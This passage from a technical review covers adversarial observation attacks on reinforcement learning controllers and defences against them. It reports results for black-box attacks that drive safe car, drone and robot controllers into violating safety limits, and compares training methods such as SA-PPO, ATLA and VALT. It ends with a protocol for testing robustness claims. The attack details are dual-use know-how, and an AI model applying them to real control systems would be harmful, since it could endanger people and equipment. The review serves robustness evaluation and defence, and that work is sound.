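The researchers also attacked DDPG agents, which learn a critic for $Q$ during training. For each task, they trained 11 agents and reported results for the one with the median reward under the strongest attack. The critic attack in these experiments uses the corrected form.

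| Task | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Critic | Robust Sarsa | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.2 | 1,487 | 1,473 | 187 | 336 | 142 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,302 | 3,086 | 2,504 | 606 | 606 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 0.3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 | 92 |
| Reacher | 1.5 | −4.4 | −8.7 | −24.4 | −21.7 | −27.9 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 1,870 | 1,828 | 1,301 | 959 | 790 |

Attacks using the critic from training worked better than Robust Sarsa on Ant and Reacher but had no effect on Inverted Pendulum. Perhaps the policy already chose the actions with the highest $Q$, where the critic is flat. An evaluation that used only the training critic would have made the pendulum agent look perfectly robust.

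Robust Sarsa also did far more damage than MAD to the PPO walkers in the 2021 study of learned attackers and in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025).

The results of these repetitions also depend heavily on the individual agent. MAD left the walker with 97% of its unattacked reward in the 2020 and 2025 tests, but only 64% in 2021. In Duan and colleagues' car tasks, the gap between FGSM and 50-iteration PGD was between 1% and 11% of the unattacked reward. A difference of that size might reverse with another training run.

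Duan and colleagues' three experiments probably do not settle this. Without an attack, the reward on Circle varied by only 0.02 around an average of 42.1. Separately trained agents would normally differ more, so all three experiments may have tested the same agent. Mohan and colleagues also seem to have used one trained agent per task and algorithm, with three seeds for the test episodes.

### A test that changes only the loss

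*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* reports a more controlled comparison. The researchers call their attack sign-PGD, but it matches the definition of BIM used here. It starts at the clean observation, takes 25 sign steps of $0.05\,\varepsilon$, clips after each step and returns the last point.

The attacks target safe reinforcement learning agents, which learn to earn reward while limiting a separate cost. In the simulated car and drone tasks, the cost is the number of time steps on which the vehicle crosses a boundary or, in some tasks, goes too fast. An episode lasts at most 300 steps, so its cost cannot exceed 300.

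The attack predicts the next state and scores how unsafe it looks. The score comes from a network that the researchers trained to distinguish the states a safe expert visits from those a learning agent visits. As a control, they trained three more networks on shuffled labels, which removed any useful information about safety, and left the rest of the attack unchanged.

| Perturbation at ε = 0.10 | CarCircle | CarRun | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
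|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Uniform random noise | 39.1 | 34.0 | 11.7 | 128.8 |
| Attack with shuffled labels | 52.8 | 49.8 | 14.9 | 83.9 |
| Attack with correct labels | 100.7 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 267.1 |

Each figure is an average cost over 20 episodes, and a higher cost means a more harmful attack. Using the correct labels raised the cost by 41% on CarRun and more than quadrupled it on DroneCircle. With shuffled labels, the attack follows the gradient of the wrong loss. On DroneRun, it did less harm than random noise, even with 25 iterations and access to the victim's own network.

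### Attacks without the victim's gradients

In that comparison the attacker used the victim's gradients, but the full attack uses gradients from a substitute policy. The attacker trained the networks needed for the full attack using 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a practice copy of the task.

The substitute's gradients worked almost as well as the victim's own in some tasks. At a budget of 0.10, the cost was 96.8 on CarCircle, 58.5 on CarRun and 43.2 on DroneCircle, averaged over 50 episodes. On DroneRun, the cost fell from 267.1 with the victim's gradients to 65.6 with the substitute's, which was lower than with random noise. A perturbation that harmfully changes the substitute's action may affect the victim quite differently.

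The attack became effective again on DroneRun with a larger budget of 0.20, which raised the cost to 256, so the drone broke a safety rule on most time steps. Across four car and drone tasks and the MetaDrive driving simulator, with three budgets each, the attack without the victim's gradients beat random perturbations in 12 of 15 cases. In seven cases it also beat two attacks that used the victim's own critics.

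The recordings can come from an agent other than the victim. Tests on 11 pairs of separately trained agents used one agent's recordings to attack the other. Over three budgets per pair, the median cost was 1.03 times the cost with the victim's own recordings. Keeping a controller's network secret therefore gives limited protection if recordings of another safe agent doing the same task are available.

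The researchers also tried simpler losses that push the predicted state away from the recorded ones, toward unusual states that are not necessarily dangerous. These losses require no training in the task, and the rest of the attack stayed the same. At a budget of 0.10, the best of them reached costs of 62.6 on CarCircle, 32.3 on CarRun and 17.8 on DroneCircle, well below the costs reached with the learned safety score.

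### Damage that the return hides

An attack can make an agent unsafe without lowering its return much. On MetaDrive, the safety cost counts time steps above 10 km/h. At a budget of 0.007, the attack raised the average cost from 0.01 to 11.93, while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. On DroneRun, increasing the budget from 0.05 to 0.20 raised the cost from 9 to 256 but also raised the return from 829 to 964, so the larger budget would seem less harmful if only the return were measured.

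Total cost can mislead too, because an episode that ends in a crash has less time to accumulate violations. On DroneCircle, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% at a budget of 0.01 to 94% at 0.20. The cost per time step rose from 0.092 to 0.264 over the same range, but total cost fell at the larger budgets. Reporting the cost per step and the share of episodes that ended early alongside the total avoids this confusion.

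### A robot with a camera

The same researchers tested their attack on a small wheeled robot that drove around an indoor track. A separate network compressed each camera image into 128 numbers. The policy combined these with the robot's measured speed and turning rate, then chose the throttle and steering. The attack changed each of these 130 numbers by up to 0.1.

Each test segment lasted up to 300 time steps and ended early if the robot left the track. The cost is the percentage of steps on which the robot broke a speed or turning limit, or did not drive because it had already left the track.

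| Loss | Source of gradients | Segments that left the track | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random noise | none | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Safety score | substitute | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Squared action distance | substitute | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Distance between action distributions | substitute | 6 of 15 | 30.8% |
| Critic for future cost | victim | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |
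| Safety score | victim | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |
| Squared action distance | victim | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |

When the attacker used the victim's own gradients, the safety score and plain action distance were about equally damaging as losses. When the attacker used a substitute's gradients, the safety score did much more damage. A perturbation that changes the substitute's action as much as possible may not change the victim's action much, whereas one that pushes towards an unsafe state is more likely to harm both. But five segments per attack are too few to show that the choice of loss makes no difference when the attacker has the victim's gradients.

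The victim's critic for future cost worked poorly as an attack objective, even though the attacker had full access to it. This critic estimates the value of a state, so the attack has the same flaw as minimising $V$ on a PPO agent. The researchers add that the critic was nearly flat within the perturbation budget and that following its gradient mostly reduced the throttle, which is a fairly safe error for a car.

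The robot results show that small changes inside the control software can drive a real robot off its track. The attack altered the compressed description directly, and there may be no real image that would produce the altered numbers. The results therefore do not show that someone could achieve the same effect by placing a sticker in front of the camera or shining a light at it. The assumed attacker has compromised the robot's perception software, and the experiments did not include attempts to fool the camera itself.

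## Training against the attack and testing robustness claims

To make a network robust, a developer has to train it on the inputs that harm it most, and these change as the network learns. For an image classifier with parameters $\theta$, Mądry and colleagues write the task as

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\eta,\, y_i).$$

An iterative attack such as BIM or PGD approximately solves the inner maximization, which is the attacker's problem, for each training image. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed images. For a policy, the loss is the negative of the return, and the attacker can falsify every observation in an episode.

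### Attacking the agent while it learns

The most direct way to copy this method is to attack the agent during training and let it learn from the results. Zhang and colleagues tried this with PPO, attacking either half or all of the time steps. The table shows the trained agents' average rewards without attacks.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Half the steps attacked | All steps attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
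| Hopper | 3,168 | 174 | 6 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | −11 | −113 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 234 | 141 |

The agents trained under attack barely learned the task. One likely reason is that attacking a policy changes its later training data. A false observation changes the robot's action and therefore the states it visits, whereas perturbing an image doesn't affect the next image a classifier sees. If an agent keeps falling over under attack early in training, it never experiences the later part of a good run. The best response to a false observation also depends on which true states the attacker could have altered to produce it, whereas a perturbed image keeps its correct label.

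The training attack was a poor choice too. It minimised $V(x)$, which the researchers themselves consider the wrong objective for perturbed observations.

Such a collapse doesn't always happen. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, agents trained against a critic-based attack earned 2,755 on Hopper and 4,058 on Walker2d without an attack. But under the strongest attack they earned 291 and 733, less than ordinary PPO agents did (636 and 1,086). Both papers show that this kind of training doesn't reliably make an agent robust, but their results differ on how much it lowers reward without an attack.

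The DDPG results don't resolve the disagreement. In Zhang and colleagues' table, agents attacked on half their training steps have exactly the same rewards and standard deviations as ordinary agents on all five tasks when not under attack, which is almost certainly a copying error.

### Penalising changes in the action

Zhang and colleagues' own method, SA-PPO (state-adversarial PPO), lets the agent gather its experience without interference. It adds a penalty to the PPO loss:

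$$L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \kappa \sum_s \max_{x \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\big).$$

In each round of training, the agent acts for 2,048 time steps and records the states it visits. For each recorded state, an inner solver searches for the false observation that most changes the action distribution. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to earn more reward and react less to those false observations, with the weight $\kappa$ setting the balance. The budget reaches its full size after three quarters of training.

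The researchers tried two inner solvers, MAD's noisy search run for ten steps and a convex relaxation that gives an upper bound on the worst case. The search can miss the worst observation, so a small penalty doesn't prove that the policy is insensitive. A small penalty from the relaxation does prove this for the recorded states, but the bound may be far too pessimistic. The relaxation takes a few times as long as an ordinary pass through the network.

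The next table shows the average reward without an attack, followed by the reward under the strongest of five attacks.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO, noisy search | SA-PPO, relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

Robustness improved on every task, but by very different amounts. The agent trained with the noisy search kept 92% of its reward under attack on Humanoid but only 40% on Hopper. SA-PPO also raised the unattacked reward on Humanoid. This may be partly because PPO is hard to tune for that task. The ordinary agent reached a reward of only about 2,000 with published settings, and the researchers had to search for better ones. SA-PPO did well with both groups of settings, so the penalty seems to make training more stable.

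The agents trained with the noisy search also need to be tested against an attacker that learns by trial and error. All the attacks in this comparison except random noise followed gradients, so the training may partly have made the networks' gradients misleading, which would not affect such an attacker.

In the 2021 tests, a learned attacker reduced the rewards of SA-PPO agents more than Robust Sarsa did. The reward fell to 2,908 on Walker2d, compared with 3,808 under Robust Sarsa, and to 2,511 on Ant, compared with 3,412. A stronger penalty would not necessarily have helped. On Hopper, the researchers raised the penalty weight $\kappa$ as high as 1.0, where the unattacked reward was only 1,436. No value they tested made SA-PPO as robust as the best agents trained with a learned attacker.

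### Putting a bound in the training loss

RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues proposed in 2021, also computes bounds on the network's output, but uses them in the training loss. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. RADIAL calculates the lowest probability that any false observation in the box could give a good action, and the highest that one could give a bad action. It puts these pessimistic probabilities into the loss and mixes the result with the ordinary loss.

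This training doesn't run an attack, so it doesn't depend on a search finding the worst observation. The loss also distinguishes between harmful and harmless changes, whereas SA-PPO's penalty treats a change towards a better action like any other. However, loose bounds can make the policy more cautious than necessary. Ali and colleagues' walker results are doubtful, so they help little in judging the method.

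### Training the agent and attacker in turn

A smooth policy can still produce bad plans. If the shortest route runs along a cliff, a small position error is dangerous even when the steering responds gradually. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) therefore exposes the agent to an attacker that plans ahead.

In each round, the agent trains with PPO against the current attacking network, then that network trains with PPO against the current agent. The inner solver is thus a partly trained network rather than a gradient search. The agent has to learn from the false observations it received, as the researchers found that using the true states for its updates gave worse results.

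Memory can help an agent under attack. If the attacker's behaviour is fixed, the agent faces a decision problem in which the true state is hidden, but past observations may reveal it. In a small grid world, a controller with eight memory states almost eliminated the effect of an attacker that kept leading an ordinary agent into traps. For the robots, the researchers used an LSTM, a network that carries information from one time step to the next. They also combined ATLA with SA-PPO's penalty, using two noisy search steps.

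They trained 21 agents with each method and reported results for the one with median robustness. The table again gives the unattacked reward followed by the lowest reward under attack.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA with LSTM | ATLA with LSTM and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
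| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The combination was the most robust on all four tasks. The penalty mattered most for ATLA on Ant, probably because an observation with 111 numbers gives an attacker many ways to exploit a sensitive network. Using an LSTM without ATLA did not protect the agent, whose lowest reward was −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah.

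The paper's text says that ATLA without an LSTM outperformed SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but its table shows that this version earned less than SA-PPO on both tasks under the strongest attack, with 976 on Hopper and 2,213 on Walker2d. The evidence for replacing SA-PPO's penalty with ATLA therefore comes from the LSTM agents.

### Using the agent's own critic

ATLA needs roughly twice as much simulated experience as ordinary training because the agent and attacker learn from separate episodes. It suits PPO better than SAC because PPO discards its experience after each update, while SAC stores it and learns from it repeatedly. An attacker trained on those stored episodes would learn to attack old versions of the agent.

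*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) avoids a separate learning process for the attacker. The attacker gains whatever return the agent loses, so the attacker's value function is the negative of the agent's. The agent's critic can therefore also guide the attacker, provided it estimates the return under continued attack.

One version of their method, VALT-EPS, builds this into the critic's training target:

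$$y = r + \gamma\big[\,p\,V(s', x^*) + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,V(s', x)\,\big].$$

Here $V(s',x)$ is the estimated value when the true state is $s'$ and the agent sees $x$. The observation $x^*$ comes from two PGD steps that minimise $Q$ from a random start, while the $x$ in the second term is uniform random noise within the box. The number $p$ sets the weight on the worst case. The critic evaluates the action in the true state, as in the corrected critic attack. The policy then learns from the same mixture of false observations.

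A second version, VALT-SOFT, replaces the PGD search with a small attacking network that learns from the critic. Neither version needs extra episodes. The comparison below includes Robust-SAC, which adds Zhang and colleagues' penalty to SAC. The second number in each cell is the lowest average under any attack, including four learned attackers.

| Task | Ordinary SAC | Robust-SAC | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
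|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,199 / 2,979 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 3,228 / 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 5,866 / 337 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 5,604 / 4,981 |
| Ant | 6,583 / −1,953 | 6,790 / 68 | 6,332 / 1,487 | 6,719 / 2,757 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 / −51 | 6,350 / 2,026 | 6,027 / 4,647 | 5,881 / 3,584 |

The new methods helped most on Ant and HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, the simple penalty did better than both new methods. Hopper had little room for improvement because ordinary SAC lost only 7% of its reward there, while the reward of an ordinary PPO policy fell from 3,018 to 871 in the same tests. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that SAC's bonus for random actions makes it more robust, but that can't be enough by itself, because ordinary SAC did badly on the other three tasks.

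Results with different training data support the explanation for the collapse of attacked PPO agents. On Ant, VALT-SOFT failed when the agent always acted on false observations, because it became too pessimistic. A half-and-half mixture of true and false observations generally worked well.

### The cost in unattacked reward

The trade-off is clearest on HalfCheetah. Without an attack, VALT-EPS earned 45% less reward there than SAC, and SA-PPO earned 49% less than PPO. For a developer who wants the highest average reward, ordinary SAC would be better than VALT-EPS unless attacks occurred in more than about 51% of episodes. ATLA with the penalty earned only 13% less than PPO without an attack, so it would beat ordinary PPO if attacks occurred in more than about 15% of episodes. Average reward is the wrong measure, though, if a single fall could destroy the robot or injure someone.

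The reward lost on HalfCheetah may be due to the training method rather than the task. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* assumes that no permitted false observation changes the best action. If that is true here, a better method could recover the lost reward. But if some false observations hide differences that affect which action is best, the agent has to give up some reward under any training method.

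Schott and colleagues' 2026 work on reward-preserving attacks limits the attacker during training so that the agent can still earn reward under attack. If an attack makes every action look equally hopeless, the agent has nothing to learn from. The right limit can differ between states. For example, a robot with both feet on the ground may cope with an error that would topple it in mid-stride.

### What surviving an attack proves

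If a policy earns 3,000 points under BIM, its worst-case return is at most 3,000, apart from sampling error. It could be far lower, because a stronger attack might exist. Testing with an attack can therefore prove that a policy is vulnerable, but not that it is robust.

Convex relaxation provides a limit from the other side. For a given state it produces a number $U_s$ such that

$$\max_{x \in B(s)} \|\pi(x) - \pi(s)\| \le U_s .$$

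This certificate proves that no false observation in the box can change the action by more than $U_s$. The largest change that BIM finds is a lower bound on the maximum possible change, so the maximum lies between that change and $U_s$.

A simple form of relaxation tracks the range of each value through the network. Suppose a policy computes $h_1 = \max(0, 2x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x)$ and outputs $a = h_1 - h_2$. The true observation is 0.5 and the budget is 0.1. Since $x$ stays positive, $a$ equals $x$, and the action can change by at most 0.1. The range of $h_1$ is 0.8 to 1.2, and that of $h_2$ is 0.4 to 0.6. Combining the extremes gives an action range of 0.2 to 0.8, so the certified change is 0.3. This bound is correct but three times the true maximum, because no single observation gives both the highest $h_1$ and the lowest $h_2$. Tighter methods track how the two values depend on the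 same input.

Zhang and colleagues report that, on all five tasks, their certified limits on the action were several times smaller for DDPG agents trained with the penalty than for other DDPG agents. These limits don't bound the return. To bound it, an evaluator would have to calculate everything that could happen to the robot after each permitted change, and the general theorem on lost value is too loose to help.

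Discrete actions sometimes allow a stronger guarantee. The researchers' certificate for Pong covers every action in the test episodes, so it also guarantees the scores of those episodes, though not of episodes with other starting conditions. This guarantee becomes impractical when some actions remain uncertain. With two possible actions at each of 30 time steps, an evaluator would have to check over a billion episodes.

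### How a weak test flatters an agent

An attack that relies on a poor critic can make an agent look almost invulnerable. Zhang and colleagues used newly trained critics to attack the SA-PPO hopper that had been trained with the noisy search. When the critic was trained without the penalty that keeps its estimates smooth, the agent still earned a reward of 3,643 under attack, slightly more than it earned unattacked. Adding the penalty lowered the reward to 1,403 for the same policy and attack budget.

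A critic trained under attack can be especially useful to an evaluator. Nakanishi and colleagues trained one SAC agent on HalfCheetah together with a PPO attacker. PGD using that agent's own critic reduced its reward to 1,823, while the four learned attackers reduced it to between 2,052 and 3,206. This is probably because the critic predicts what happens when the attack continues. The PPO agents in the same study have no such critic, so they were not tested this way.

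Testing with only one attack loss is equally risky. MAD reduced the reward of the SA-PPO hopper trained with relaxation by 7%, from 3,704 to 3,443, while Robust Sarsa reduced it by 67%, to 1,236.

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are useless to an attacker even though harmful perturbations exist. Suppose a controller rounds its observation to the nearest 0.1 and then multiplies it by −2. If the observation is 0.04, the action is 0. The slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so BIM never moves, whatever its loss, starting point or number of iterations. Yet raising the observation by 0.02 changes the rounded value to 0.1 and the action to −0.2. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient and include it when testing the perturbation.

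Training can accidentally produce gradient masking. If the inner solver uses gradients, the network can lower its penalty either by reacting less to false observations or by making the solver's search fail, for example by saturating its outputs.

Even a learned attacker can miss a serious weakness. Nakanishi and colleagues tested a PPO walker trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty, which earned 4,323 without an attack:

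| Attack | Average reward |
|---|---|
| MAD | 4,305 |
| PGD on V | 4,162 |
| Robust Sarsa | 4,097 |
| Learned attacker, trained with PPO | 4,101 |
| PA-AD, trained with PPO | 3,967 |
| Learned attacker, trained with SAC | 293 |
| PA-AD, trained with SAC | 281 |

Changing the algorithm that trained the attacker reduced the reward by more than 90%, although the first five results had suggested that the agent was almost perfectly robust. The standard deviation under both successful attacks was about 900 over 20 episodes, which is roughly what one would expect if the walker fell early in 19 episodes and completed one. SAC is not always the better choice for training the attacker, since the corresponding agent on HalfCheetah did worst against the learned attacker trained with PPO.

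### A defence that trained against PGD

Duan and colleagues tested how well training against one attack protects an agent from others. They trained their simulated cars for another five million time steps against PGD with 50 iterations. The table compares the original agents with the PGD-trained ones. Without an attack, the original agents earned 26.0 on Goal, 42.1 on Circle and 9.1 on Button.

| Attack (iterations) | Goal, original | Goal, PGD-trained | Circle, original | Circle, PGD-trained | Button, original | Button, PGD-trained |
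|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 23.1 | 23.9 | 40.9 | 38.5 | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| PGD (50) | 24.6 | 24.7 | 41.4 | 39.9 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| PGD (100) | 23.0 | 22.4 | 40.9 | 39.5 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| DAPGD (50) | 20.1 | 22.7 | 33.4 | 38.0 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| DAPGD (100) | 20.0 | 21.2 | 33.5 | 37.9 | 5.4 | 8.0 |

Testing the trained agents only with the attack used in their training would overestimate their robustness. On all three tasks, the agents earned less reward under a single FGSM step than under 50 iterations of PGD, although the difference on Button is within the noise. Doubling PGD's iterations reduced the reward on Goal from 24.7 to 22.4. DAPGD produced the lowest reward on each task.

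The extra training still helped against DAPGD, particularly on Circle, where the reward under 50 iterations rose from 33.4 to 38.0. But on the same task, the trained agents did worse than the original ones under PGD itself. PGD had barely harmed the original agents there, which left little room for improvement, and the training may have made them drive worse in general.

Readers can't check this because the paper doesn't report the trained agents' reward without an attack. It also has no control group that received five million more steps of ordinary training, so some of the changes may be unrelated to the attack.

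The missing score also affects the main number Duan and colleagues report, that DAPGD lowered the trained agents' reward by 25.38% more than the best other attack. One can reproduce this number from their results only by treating the reward under 50-step PGD as the unattacked reward. The 50-step PGD row is unlikely to be a mislabeled unattacked score, since another attack left a higher reward on Circle (40.4). If the true unattacked rewards are higher than those in the PGD row, DAPGD's percentage advantage is smaller.

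### A test protocol

These failures suggest a minimum standard for anyone who claims that a continuous control policy is robust:

1. State the budget $\varepsilon$ in physical units or in standard deviations, and say whose data set the scale. Report the step size $\alpha$, the number of iterations $N$, the starting point, the number of restarts and the loss.
2. Give every agent's reward without an attack. If a defence involves extra training, train a control agent for the same number of steps.
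3. Include random noise with the same budget. If a gradient attack does no more harm than noise, look for a fault in its loss or gradients before calling the agent robust. Measure how far the attack moved the observation, which reveals a stalled start.
4. Plot the return against $N$, once with $\alpha$ fixed and once with $\alpha N$ fixed, and continue until both curves are flat.
5. Plot the return against $\varepsilon$. A larger box contains every perturbation in a smaller one, so a clear rise in the curve means that the search is failing. Extend the plot to budgets so large that the attacker can show the agent the same observation at every step. If the agent still performs well, either the attack is broken or the task doesn't require sensors.
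6. Use several losses, including action distance, a distance between distributions and a $Q$ critic. Train new critics with different smoothness penalties, including none. For policies with saturated outputs, also run the attack on the values before saturation.
7. Train attackers that don't use the victim's gradients, with at least two learning algorithms. These can find weaknesses that gradient masking hides.
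8. Select the strongest attacker on one set of episodes and measure its effect on another. Suppose that 100 equally strong attackers each run for 50 episodes and rewards have a standard deviation of 800. The lowest of the 100 averages will typically be about 280 points too low by chance alone.
9. Train several agents with different random seeds, attack all of them, and report the median, the spread and the worst agent. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents per task for their main PPO comparison, because results can vary greatly between training runs with identical settings.
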